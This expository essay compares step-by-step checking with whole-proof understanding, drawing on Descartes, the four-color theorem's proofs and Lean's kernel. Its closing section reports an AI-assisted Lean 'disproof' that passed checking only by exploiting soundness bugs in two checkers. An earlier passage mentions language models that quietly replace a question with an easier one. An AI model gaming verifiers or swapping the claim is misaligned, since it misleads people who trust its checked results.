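# Checking every step or grasping the whole: two standards for trusting AI

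## Two standards: checking every step and grasping the whole

People can come to trust a long argument by checking each step or by understanding how the whole works. The same choice arises for a computer program, for the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers, and for the network of artificial neurons inside the model. Mathematicians and philosophers have worked out the difference most fully for proofs, so a short proof is a good place to begin.

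In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris use a toy example, the claim that n² + 3n is even for every integer n. Every integer is either even or odd. If n is even, it equals 2k for some integer k, and n² + 3n equals 2(2k² + 3k), which is even. If n is odd, it equals 2k + 1 for some integer k, and n² + 3n equals 2(2k² + 5k + 2), which is also even. So the claim holds for every integer.

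A reader can check this argument line by line by expanding the brackets and confirming that a factor of 2 comes out each time and that every integer falls under one of the two cases. The reader can also grasp the argument as a whole, since it consists of two cases that cover everything and end the same way. The reason is even clearer when n² + 3n is written as n(n + 3). Since n and n + 3 differ by an odd number, one of them is even, so their product is even.

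An argument or process is *locally checkable* if a person or machine can verify each step separately, without understanding the whole. It is *globally surveyable* if a person can take it in as a whole and say why it works. Short arguments are usually both, while long ones may be only one. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) makes a related distinction between mathematical knowledge (the available results and their supporting arguments) and understanding (a grasp of how the ideas depend on one another). The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to some seventeen million lines of code, and two organisations certified it the day after its release, so mathematicians had the knowledge before the understanding.

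### Surveyability from Descartes to Bassler

René Descartes wanted both to check every step and to grasp the whole. Rule III of his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* (English translation 1954) describes deduction as a chain. Nobody sees all the links of a long chain at once, but a person who has gone through them in order, and remembers that each joins the next, knows that the last link connects to the first. The weakness of this method is that it relies on memory. Someone who has learnt how A relates to B, B to C, C to D and D to E does not automatically see how A relates to E.

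The remedy in Rule VII is to run through the chain repeatedly, faster each time, until the thinker barely relies on memory and seems to have "a simultaneous intuition of the whole". According to Rule XI, this exercise makes the conclusion more certain and the thinker better able to make further discoveries. Descartes also warned against haste, because people who hurry skip intermediate conclusions, and "the least oversight immediately breaks the chain". Thinkers therefore come to grasp the whole by checking the parts, and they cannot skip that checking.

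Later writers separated the two standards. Ochigame (2023), in *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*, takes from the philosopher Ian Hacking a contrast between a "Cartesian" ideal, in which one totally understands a proof all at once, and a "Leibnizian" ideal, in which every step can be checked mechanically, line by line. The labels are a little unfair to Descartes, whose *Rules* contain both. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2023), in *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics*, says he feels divided between the two ideals and seldom feels able to understand a proof all at once. Neither ideal describes what mathematicians normally do, which Ochigame roughly characterizes as a mixture. A proof is valid in principle if every step would pass a strict check back to the axioms, but almost nobody carries out that check. Mathematicians rely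 instead on understanding the general strategy and on trusting specialists for the parts they cannot follow.

The word "surveyable" comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote in remarks from 1939 and 1940 that a mathematical proof must be surveyable. What he meant is in dispute, and Fery (2014), in *Wittgenstein's Relation to Formalism*, sets out three readings:

- Felix Mühlhölzer, in *A mathematical proof must be surveyable* (2006), takes the word to mean that people can reproduce a proof with certainty, in the way they reproduce a picture. Wittgenstein's aim, on this reading, was critical: the proofs in logical foundations for mathematics, such as Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, fail even this modest test.
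- Stefan Majetschak connects the word to Wittgenstein's later philosophy of language, where a surveyable presentation is one that lets people see connections.
- James Robert Brown finds in Wittgenstein a tolerant view on which a diagram can be a proof, so that the idea behind a proof matters more than the written signs.

The logician Ali Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, stays close to Mühlhölzer in holding that a surveyable proof need not be short, easy, or graspable at once, so long as people can recognise and reproduce it. If that is right, Wittgenstein's demand is weaker than global surveyability as defined above, because someone could copy a proof perfectly without knowing why it works. The readings of Majetschak and Brown are closer to global surveyability.

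Bassler (2006), in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, proposed distinguishing local from global surveyability because the debate had stayed too narrow. Lamberov (2024), in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, explains that a proof is globally surveyable when people understand its structure and general idea, and locally surveyable when they understand each step and recognise which rule of inference justifies it. Drawing on work by Andrei Rodin, Lamberov adds an intermediate kind, "mesoscopic" surveyability, in which a person grasps elementary steps in groups, much as a topologist pictures a knot being turned over without listing every small movement. Lamberov expects certain proof-checking software to support this, because its formal language has a geometric interpretation, so blocks of code correspond to things a person can visualise. This is still a proposal, and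 Lamberov says that the links between these ideas need further study, probably including empirical work.

### Part or whole, person or machine

Lamberov judges the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem to be globally but not locally surveyable. Discussions of surveyability often confuse the question of what is checked, a part or the whole, with the question of who checks it, a person or a machine. A reader who thinks first of the computer might expect the reverse of Lamberov's verdict, since the machine went through the individual cases and people complained of not seeing the proof. The two verdicts do not really conflict, because they answer different questions.

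Bassler's local surveyability requires a *person* to follow each step, and no person can follow that many. Local checkability is a weaker requirement, because a machine can do the checking. Global surveyability requires a person by definition. A machine can test a whole, for instance by running a finished program on ten thousand inputs, but passing those tests does not show anyone why the program works.

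In a 1978 lecture quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Wolfgang Haken, one of the two mathematicians behind the four-color proof, distinguished the *proof*, a finite sequence of elementary logical steps, from the *demonstration* that a human being reads. He said the computer could have printed the proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Thomas Tymoczko, who considered surveyability one of the marks of a proof, took the omission of those pages much more seriously than Haken did.

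Ochigame's history of proof standards seems to show a gradual change in who checks proofs. For a long proof, one person understands the strategy and follows the parts one at a time. For a highly specialised proof, different groups of trusted specialists each understand a part, and possibly nobody understands them all. For a proof written as code, a program checks every step, and people need only understand, or trust, the encoding of the statement at the end. Ochigame then described trusting the programs that constructed and checked a proof without understanding the proof at all. As far as he knew in 2023, no important theorem had yet required this standard, and he predicted intense debate over whether mathematicians should accept it.

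### Understanding as reconstructing a plan

"Say why it works" is imprecise, and Hamami and Morris offer a way to make it more precise. They start from Henri Poincaré's observation that some people say they understand a proof once they have confirmed each of its inferences, but most also want to know "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another".

Hamami and Morris answer that a proof is the record of an activity with a goal, like a journey, and that such an activity has a plan behind it. The plan is a tree whose root is the intention to show the theorem. Each intention "to show" something splits into more specific intentions, and the splitting stops at intentions "to infer", which a person can carry out in one deductive step. In the toy example, the root is the intention to show that n² + 3n is even. It splits into showing this for even n, showing it for odd n, and inferring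 the general claim from the two results. The branch for even n splits again into writing n as 2k and then showing that the resulting expression is a multiple of 2.

On this account, a person understands a proof if and only if they meet two conditions. The first is *tracking*, which means recovering the tree from the text. The second concerns *rationality*, and requires being able to reproduce the reasoning behind each split themselves. Here that means knowing that treating even and odd integers separately is a standard method when a claim concerns all integers.

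A verifier needs none of this. They go through the inferences in the order of the text and need to know only that each is valid and that the last one yields the theorem. They reach the toy proof's closing inference last, but it is part of the first decision in the plan. *proof checking not line by line* (2020), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, describes reading a proof line by line as a bit like following a chess game by confirming that every move was legal.

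Hamami and Morris test their account on James McKay's 1959 proof of Cauchy's theorem about finite groups. The proof is easy to verify but hard to understand. A finite group is a finite set with a well-behaved multiplication and an identity element, written 1. The theorem says that if a prime p divides the number n of elements in the group, then multiplying p copies of some element other than 1 gives 1. McKay's argument goes as follows.

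1. Consider all lists of p elements whose product, taken in order, is 1. The first p − 1 entries can be anything, and they force the last one, so there are n to the power p − 1 such lists.
2. Put two lists in the same class if rotating one gives the other. Because p is prime, a class contains exactly p lists, unless all the entries of a list are equal, in which case that list is alone in its class.
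3. A list with all entries equal to x belongs to the collection exactly when x multiplied by itself p times gives 1. Let r be the number of such x, and s the number of classes of size p. Then r + sp = n^(p−1).
4. Since p divides n, it divides the right-hand side. It also divides sp, so it must divide r. The identity element is one solution, so r is not zero. It is therefore at least p, and there are other solutions.

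A student can confirm every line of this proof with very little algebra and still have no idea why anyone would think of counting lists. In Hamami and Morris's terms, the student has failed on the rationality side. The steps would look almost inevitable if the student saw that rotation sorts the lists into batches of p and that the theorem is about whatever is left over.

On this account, understanding comes in degrees, according to how much of the tree a person has reconstructed, and a person can locate a gap in understanding by pointing to the split that makes no sense. The account is also compatible with Jeremy Avigad's alternative, which identifies understanding a proof with having certain abilities, such as outlining it, picking out its key points, or explaining why a step was to be expected, all of which can be tested.

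Hamami and Morris also consider a proof that no human planned, such as one produced by an AI system trained on human proofs. A reader may approach it as if it had a plan to recover. If it never had one, a reader who succeeds has constructed the plan. Similarly, some of Euler's and Gauss's proofs anticipate group-theoretic methods, so later mathematicians could find plans in them that were unthinkable when the proofs were written. A proof can therefore become globally surveyable after it is written, through the work of someone other than its author.

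Many mathematicians would not accept a certificate of correctness in place of understanding. Efim Zelmanov writes in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) that if a program approved a proof with no visible big ideas, he would probably keep thinking about the problem as though the approval did not exist. Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. Enayat makes a related point by drawing on the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who valued proofs for methods and connections that the theorem alone leaves out. These are good reasons to want understanding, but they are not by themselves reasons to doubt a theorem whose steps have all passed a reliable check.

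### Why checked parts may not settle the whole

The most obvious reason for doubt is that small chances of error accumulate, so Descartes's chain becomes less reliable as it gets longer, even when each link is very likely to be sound. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each step is right with probability 0.999, and the errors are independent. The probability that all the steps are right is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 0.37. To raise that to 0.99, each step would have to be right with probability about 0.99999.

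The 0.37 is the probability that every *step* is right, and a conclusion can still be true when a step is wrong. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern finds that serious flaws in accepted proofs are common, but that flawed proofs of true claims seem to be much more common than proofs of false ones. Gwern describes the evidence as almost entirely anecdotal. In *There's more to mathematics than rigour and proofs*, the mathematician Terence Tao describes one way this can happen. An experienced mathematician may write an argument that contains a number of typos and formal slips but is sound as a whole, because the slips carry through part of the argument before other slips cancel them.

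The other qualification is about independence. It is a rough approximation for a human reader, whose lapses of attention are somewhat scattered. For a mechanical checker it fails. A program treats the same kind of step the same way every time, so if its rule for some kind of inference is faulty, it will pass every bad step that exploits the fault. The sum then looks quite different. Say there is one chance in a thousand that the checker has a fault that matters for the proof at hand, and that it is otherwise perfect. The probability that all the steps are right is then at least 0.999, whether the proof has a thousand steps or a million. (A longer proof may exercise more of the checker's rules, so length is not entirely free.)

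Repeating a mechanical check, on the other hand, gains almost nothing. Two independent human readers who each miss a given error one time in twenty will both miss it one time in four hundred, but running the same program twice mostly reproduces the same mistake. Even two different programs may share faults because, as *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) points out, a checking program depends on compilers, operating systems and layers of hardware that its users rarely see. The reliability of a mechanical check therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the checker rather than the length of the argument.

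Looking at an argument as a whole can reveal an error that nobody has found in its steps. Tao's advice to mathematicians on detecting errors distinguishes local errors, where a particular step does not follow, from global ones, which show up when the whole argument would prove too much. Suppose someone offers a long proof that n² + 3n is always even, and a reader notices that it never uses the fact that 3 is odd. The same proof would then show that n² + 2n is always even, which is false because it equals 3 when n = 1. The reader therefore knows that the proof contains a mistake before finding the faulty line, and perhaps without having read most of the lines.

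Lipton's blog post recommends a check of this kind for claimed solutions to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Researchers have proved results, known as barriers, showing that several broad families of methods cannot settle it. A proof should state how it gets around these barriers before anyone spends effort on the details.

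A view of the whole can also mislead. A sensible plan can fail because of one false lemma that looked routine, and people can feel they understand something when they do not. For example, someone who had absorbed only McKay's general idea of rotating lists could easily miss that it needs p to be prime. With lists of four entries, a class can have two members, and the count in step 3 is wrong.

### Four conditions

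People who accept a whole because someone or something has checked its steps rely on four conditions. The list is a way to compare the quite different cases in the sections that follow, not an established taxonomy.

*Soundness* means that the checker does not pass wrong steps. A shop assistant may check every banknote under an ultraviolet lamp, but if the lamp does not reveal good forgeries, the till may still contain forged notes. The calculations above about human and mechanical checkers are about soundness.

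*Specification* means that the claim someone checked is the claim people care about. A suit cut exactly to the measurements on an order form will not fit if the form belongs to another customer. This kind of mismatch is easy to overlook in mathematics. A contributor to *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, describes language models that rewrite a question into one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent. Such a proof can be valid at every step and still not establish the original claim. Ochigame notes that even when a proof is written in code, people still have to read the encoded statement and check that it expresses the intended claim, which for some modern definitions means working through thousands of lines.

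*Faithfulness* means that the steps someone checked are the ones that produced the result, with nothing important left out. An auditor may find no error in a company's accounts while the company runs its real business from a second set of books. This condition hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because the written steps are all the support the theorem needs, however its author came to think of them. It matters much more when the steps are supposed to record how something reached a decision.

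*Composition* means that if each step is right, the whole is right. It fails when a doctor prescribes two drugs that are each safe for the patient alone but dangerous together. Composition always holds in deductive logic, because valid inferences from true premises can only lead to a true conclusion. Outside logic, someone has to establish it case by case, and approving each step separately does not do that.

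## The four-color theorem: a proof accepted without a full human reading

The four-color theorem is the classic case of a result that mathematicians accept although no person has followed every step of its proof. The theorem is that four colors are enough to color any flat map, with each country in one piece, so that no two countries sharing a stretch of border, rather than just a point, have the same color. Francis Guthrie guessed this in 1852. Mathematicians later accepted a short, readable proof for eleven years before one of them noticed that it was wrong. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the theorem in 1976, using about 1,200 hours of computer time.

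### Kempe's proof and its error

Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published the earlier proof in 1879. Suppose that some maps need five colors, and take one with as few countries as possible, so that four colors are enough for any smaller map. Kempe showed, correctly, that every map has a country with at most five neighbors. Removing that country leaves a smaller map, which can be colored with four colors. If Kempe could always find one of those four colors for the country when it was put back, the original map would not need five, contradicting the supposition.

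A country with three or fewer neighbors always has a color left over. For a country with four neighbors, colored red, blue, green and yellow in that order around it, Kempe freed a color by recoloring part of the map. All the red and green countries that can be reached from the red neighbor without crossing another color form what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain. Exchanging the two colors throughout such a chain always leaves a legal coloring. If the chain misses the green neighbor, the exchange turns the red neighbor green, and red becomes free. If the chain includes the green neighbor, it separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one. A blue–yellow exchange starting from the blue neighbor then cannot reach the yellow one, so it frees blue.

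Kempe needed two exchanges for a country with five neighbors, and his proof fails at this step. A map of nine countries is enough to show the failure. Country M has no color yet, and countries A, B, C, D and E surround it in that order.

| Country | Borders | Color at the start | After both exchanges | A legal coloring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | A, B, C, D, E | none | blue | blue |
| A | M, B, E, P, Q | red | red | yellow |
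| B | M, A, C, Q | blue | yellow | green |
| C | M, B, D, Q, S | green | green | red |
| D | M, C, E, P, S | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| E | M, A, D, P | blue | green | green |
| P | A, D, E, Q, S | green | **blue** | red |
| Q | A, B, C, P, S | yellow | **blue** | blue |
| S | C, D, P, Q | red | red | green |

Exchanges starting at A do not free red, because a red–green chain (A, P, S, C) joins A to C and a red–yellow chain (A, Q, S, D) joins A to D. Kempe therefore tried to free blue, the color of both B and E. The red–green chain separates B from D, so a blue–yellow exchange turns B yellow without changing D. The red–yellow chain separates E from C, so a blue–green exchange turns E green without changing C. Both claims are true of the starting colors, but the exchange from B also turns Q blue and the exchange from E also turns P blue. P and Q share a border, so they cannot both be blue.

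Making the exchanges one after the other does not help. Once Q is blue, the blue–green chain from E runs through P and Q to C, so the second exchange turns C blue and M still has neighbors of all four colors. The computer scientist Georges Gonthier describes the general problem in *Formal Proof* (2008): "inverting one chain can scramble other chains".

The last column of the table shows that this map does have a four-coloring, so the example refutes Kempe's proof but not the theorem. Percy Heawood discovered the flaw in the proof in 1890 and salvaged a weaker result from it, that five colors are always enough. Robin Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998) gives a version of the five-color argument that needs only one exchange, so no second exchange can interfere with it.

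Kempe's readers could grasp the whole argument and explain why it was supposed to work. Their understanding of the plan was real, since Appel and Haken used the same plan a century later. But they missed one bad inference, from "each exchange is safe" to "both exchanges are safe together", which made the proof unsound.

### How the 1976 proof works

Appel and Haken built their proof from *configurations*, small clusters of countries in which each country has a specified number of neighbors. A set of configurations is *unavoidable* if every map contains at least one of them. A configuration is *reducible* if it cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colors. Finding an unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because a smallest map that needs five colors would have to contain a configuration that cannot occur in it. Kempe's set was unavoidable, but his proof that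 a country with five neighbors is reducible was invalid.

To find unavoidable sets, Appel and Haken built on discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch had introduced. Each country with k neighbors gets a charge of 6 − k. In a map with V countries and E borders, the charges add up to 6V − 2E, since each border makes two countries neighbors. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, Euler's formula gives E = 3V − 6, and the total is always 12. (The map above has 9 countries and 21 borders, and 54 − 42 = 12.) Moving charge between countries doesn't change the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge.

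Appel and Haken illustrate this with a simple rule. They leave out countries with fewer than five neighbors, because Kempe dealt with those correctly. Each country with five neighbors gives 1/5 of a unit to every neighbor that has seven or more neighbors.

- A country with five neighbors starts at 1. It stays positive only if it touches a country with five or six neighbors.
- A country with six neighbors starts at 0 and receives nothing.
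- A country with seven neighbors starts at −1. It becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbors have five neighbors each, and then two of those six must touch.
- A country with eight neighbors starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5. Larger countries fall even further short.

So every such map contains either two touching countries with five neighbors each, or a country with five neighbors touching a country with six. These two configurations form an unavoidable set, but neither is reducible, so Appel and Haken kept changing the rule until every country that could stay positive was in or next to a reducible configuration. They changed it about 500 times in the last stage alone. They did this part by hand, examining about 10,000 neighborhoods.

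The computer checked reducibility. Removing a configuration from the supposed smallest map leaves a map that has a four-coloring, which gives a pattern of colors to the ring of countries around the hole. If that pattern extends inward, the whole map has a four-coloring. Otherwise, the program must show that Kempe's exchanges lead to a pattern that does extend, whatever the rest of the map looks like.

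Thomas works through one pattern on a ring of six countries, colored 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, which does not extend inward. He considers the chain of countries colored 1 or 4 that starts from the first country. If the chain misses the third country, exchanging the two colors along it gives a pattern that extends. If the chain includes the third country, it separates the second from the fourth and sixth, so exchanging 2 and 3 from the second country changes only that country on the ring. The pattern becomes 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 2, which also extends. When a pattern needs several exchanges, the method recomputes the chains after each one, which is the precaution Kempe omitted.

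A ring of fourteen countries, the largest size in the proof, has almost 200,000 patterns. The final argument used 1,482 configurations. (Other accounts give 1,936 or 1,834, which are earlier stages of the same set. As *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* notes, Appel and Haken found that they could omit a last 352.)

The journal's referees checked the discharging using Appel and Haken's notes, and reducibility by running an independent program. Most of the known problems were in the part written for people, which included 85 pages of diagrams and 400 pages on microfiche. A contributor to *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994) recounts that Ulrich Schmidt had checked about 40 percent of the key pages by 1981 and corrected 15 errors, and that another reader found one more in 1984. None of these errors invalidated the proof, but they gave readers at least as much reason to worry about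 the diagrams as about the computer.

### Tymoczko's argument and three replies

Most of the philosophical debate was about the computer. In 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the proof meant changing what mathematicians mean by "proof". *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument roughly as follows.

1. A mathematical proof is convincing, surveyable and formalizable, meaning that one could write it out as a formal deduction.
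2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalizable, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Confidence in the computer fills the gap, and that confidence rests on empirical facts about machines and programs.
4. Accepting the proof therefore brings experiment into mathematics. The four-color theorem becomes the first theorem that people know *a posteriori*, through experience, and not *a priori*, by reasoning alone.

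Tymoczko did not deny that mathematicians knew the theorem to be true. The dispute was about what kind of knowledge they had. (Stuart Shanker later took the harsher view that Appel and Haken had found an empirical solution and had not proved a theorem at all.)

Secco and Pereira object that Tymoczko uses "survey" sometimes in the global sense and sometimes in the local one. They agree with Lamberov that the proof is surveyable only globally. That seems only half right. A reader can see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would be enough to prove the theorem, but the plan doesn't explain why such a set should exist, so the reader has to rely on the computer for that. Appel and Haken began unsure that they would succeed, and Thomas says that he and his colleagues found most of the discharging rules in their later proof by trial and error, with no geometric intuition behind them.

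Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A colleague's proof does not become a new kind of proof because it is too complicated for a mathematician to follow, and neither does a computer's. A worry about mistakes is a worry about whether the proof is correct. This seems a good answer to the claim that the concept of proof has changed, but it does not explain how anyone knows that the four-color proof is correct, which was the more troubling part of Tymoczko's argument.

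Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the computation brings in empirical evidence but denied that this was new. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper must believe that they made no mistake and that the figure they read at the bottom is the one they obtained. Those are beliefs about a particular event, and many traditional proofs contain such calculations. Their reply puts this theorem on the same footing as those proofs, but it also makes much of mathematics partly empirical. The philosopher Dag Prawitz was willing to call the theorem a posteriori, but added that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's.

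Tyler Burge rejected the idea that relying on the computer makes knowledge of the theorem empirical. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain the view through memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma that morning uses it without first testing their memory. The lemma rests on the remembered reasoning, not on a premise about brains. Similarly, Appel and Haken may rely on reasoning that a machine has done for them, as long as they have no reason to think it malfunctioned. Their entitlement is a priori, although later evidence could defeat it.

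The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes how Burge developed this position from his account of testimony, on which people may accept what others tell them unless they have grounds for doubt. *Testimony and the Scope of the A Priori* reports that in a 2013 postscript Burge withdrew the claim that such acceptance can give a priori warrant. The comparison between computers and memory might still hold after that retraction, but the comparison with testimony looks weaker.

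Duede and Davey also add the condition that Appel and Haken understood exactly what their program was doing at each stage. They would not extend the same entitlement to a neural network that had merely been right about every map so far, but would extend it to a proof from such a network if a transparent checker had passed it.

None of the three replies shows that the 1976 program was correct, and settling that took more checking. Burge's entitlement lapses when someone has a specific reason for doubt, and a long program that few people have read may well give them one.

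### The later proofs

Thomas wrote in 1998 that people could not verify the computer part of the 1976 proof by hand, and that as far as he knew, nobody had independently verified all of the part that people supposedly could check. Trust in the proof sometimes rested on knowing someone involved. Richard Lipton wrote in a 2009 blog post, *the four color theorem*, that he tended to believe the proof, though not from first-hand knowledge of it. He knew Appel's son, who had helped with the programming.

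Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Thomas tried to verify the proof, soon gave up, and published their own in 1997. It follows the same plan but uses 633 configurations, and 32 discharging rules instead of 487. They also moved the hardest part of the discharging argument onto the computer, in about 13,000 lines of a formal language. A person can check any one of those lines, though the team admitted they lacked the persistence to check them all. Students of Thomas and of another mathematician confirmed both computer parts, partly with their own programs.

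This largely removed the doubt about the hand-checked part by shortening that part and giving the most laborious cases to a machine, but the doubt about computers remained. Thomas conceded that his team had not proved their compiler correct or their hardware infallible. He thought a person was far more likely to make a mistake in the same amount of case-checking than every machine was to make the same error on every run.

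Gonthier was more concerned about programmers' mistakes. He argued that they are the most common cause of "computer" error and that rerunning the code does not reveal them. In 2000 he and his colleagues proved that part of the 1997 code was correct, but they then had to ask whether they had defined "correct" properly. They answered by formalizing the entire theorem, and finished in 2005. They used Coq, a proof assistant in which a small program called the kernel checks every step.

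The formal proof removed the doubt about programming errors in the case analysis, but the reader must still trust the kernel and the system it runs on, and confirm that the formal statement really is the four-color theorem. Gonthier's first version made this confirmation hard because its statement depended on technical definitions from some 5,000 lines of combinatorics. He therefore added a final version whose statement depends on about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers, which is short enough for a mathematician to read and check.

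The formal proof also produced some understanding. Spelling out every step led Gonthier to a new combinatorial version of the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop has an inside and an outside. But the proof still goes through the 633 configurations and gives no simpler reason why they are all reducible.

In March 2026, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and four colleagues, 2026) gave another proof. Earlier proofs guarantee one place in a map where a reduction is possible, while the new one guarantees a number of separate places that grows in proportion to the size of the map. These include places in "flat" regions, where every country has six neighbors and earlier methods found no reductions. A computer can therefore make many reductions at once and color a map with n countries in time that grows roughly as n log n, compared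 with n² for the 1997 method.

The new proof is in some ways harder to check than earlier ones. It uses 8,202 configurations, which no person needs to look at, and its programs group more than 2^100 possible neighborhoods into manageable batches. The checks took a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. Inoue and colleagues did not produce a formal proof, because the computation is so large that they needed C++, an ordinary programming language. They intend people to read and verify everything except the running of the programs. They also had Google's Gemini check the work, but noted that this guarantees nothing. Gonthier's proof of the four-color theorem still stands, so the remaining doubts concern the stronger result and the faster method.

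The new proof explains more about where reductions occur. But Carsten Thomassen, one of the six people who worked on it, told Quanta Magazine for *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) that he would still like a proof without a computer and would never stop thinking about one.

### Doubt about truth and the wish to understand

The mathematician William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that he thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof. In his view, knowing that the theorem was true was not enough for people, who also wanted "human understanding of a proof".

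This is too generous a description of the 1970s. Ellen Gethner, a mathematician, told Quanta Magazine that people asked what would happen if a surge of electricity made the computer miss the one configuration that mattered. Secco and Pereira repeat Appel's recollection of an early talk at which the audience split by age. Both groups were worried about mistakes, but those over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

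Thurston's reading fits the later history much better. If the unease had been only about whether the theorem was true, the formal proof of 2005 should have ended it, but Thomassen is still looking. Paul Erdős took a similar position in 1991. *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes him as writing that he would be much happier with a computer-free proof but would accept the computer proof, since "beggars cannot be choosers". Thurston compares the feeling to what people new to computers experience when they print out the first 10,000 primes and then realize that they didn't want a list of answers.

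## How a proof assistant checks a proof, and where the check has failed

Readers of Gonthier's formal proof of the four-color theorem still had to trust two things, the kernel and the statement. The same is true of proofs in Lean, the proof assistant that OpenAI and Anthropic used for their machine-checked results of 2026. That year AI systems put much more strain on trust in both, because they wrote proofs millions of lines long, which nobody was going to read, and became good at finding faults in the kernel itself.

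### From a few lines of code to a term

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a *type*, and proving the statement means constructing an expression, called a *term*, of that type. Programmers use types to catch mistakes, such as giving text to a function that needs a number. Lean checks a proof in the same way, by checking that the term has the right type.

Here is a short proof that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true.

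```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line is the statement: for any propositions p and q, given a proof h of "p and q", there is a proof of "q and p". The lines after `by` are *tactics*, instructions for building the proof. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal into two smaller goals, q and then p. The next line meets the first goal with the right half of h, and the last line meets the second with the left half. A large part of Lean called the elaborator follows these instructions and produces a term:

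```
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The kernel does not need the tactics. It takes the term and the statement and works through them as follows.

1. The statement supplies h as a proof of "p and q".
2. So `h.right` is a proof of q, and `h.left` is a proof of p.
3. `And.intro` takes a proof of one proposition and a proof of another, and returns a proof of both in that order. Here it returns a proof of "q and p".
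4. The statement asks for exactly that, so the kernel accepts the term.

If a faulty tactic had put the two halves in the wrong order, step 3 would have produced a proof of "p and q", and the kernel would have rejected the term.

The kernel also has to calculate. Chalkdust's *Can computers prove theorems?* discusses how to prove 2 + 2 = 4 from the axioms that Giuseppe Peano published in 1889, in which every number is either zero or the successor of another number. If S means "successor of", two rules define addition: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). So 2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)), which is the definition of 4. The kernel can unfold these definitions itself, so the whole proof is the word `rfl`, meaning that both sides are the same. The term for a research theorem may have many millions of parts, but the kernel checks them with the same small set of rules.

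This is why a reader can ignore most of the system. The elaborator has its own type checker, which is much bigger than the kernel and more likely to contain bugs. Mario Carneiro, who has written a formal account of Lean's logic, explained in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024) that because the kernel checks again, "you don't have to trust the elaborator to believe the results". Nor does the reader have to trust the tactics, or the person or program that wrote the proof. If any of them makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the resulting term.

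A perfect kernel would still be useless if Lean's logic were inconsistent. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro showed that this logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory, extended with an assumption about infinitely many very large infinite sets, is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that Lean's logic and the extended set theory also prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about whole numbers and sets of them. A mathematician who already accepts the extended set theory therefore takes on no new logical risk for such statements by accepting Lean's logic. The remaining risk in the check itself is a programming mistake in the kernel.

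### The Collatz "disproof"

That risk became real in July 2026, in a case involving the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody had found a counterexample.

On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It had no marked gaps, and it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains the failure in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, the proposition that has no proof in a consistent logic. Any statement follows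 from `False`, so the disproof had nothing to do with Collatz in particular. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

The two checkers had different faults. Lean's kernel skipped part of the check on a complicated kind of data-type definition, so it could miss a badly formed expression there. Nanoda did check that part, but the version Kumar used failed to compare a name in another kind of expression. The disproof contained an expression that the old nanoda would wrongly accept, placed in the part that the kernel skipped. Nanoda's maintainers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

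People usually argue for a second checker on the grounds that two independent programs rarely make the same mistake, and these two did not. But multiplying two small chances of error, as with two human readers, makes sense only if flawed proofs arrive at random, and they don't when a person or an AI system is searching for a proof that passes both checkers. Such a search can succeed if each checker has a usable fault and one proof can exploit both.

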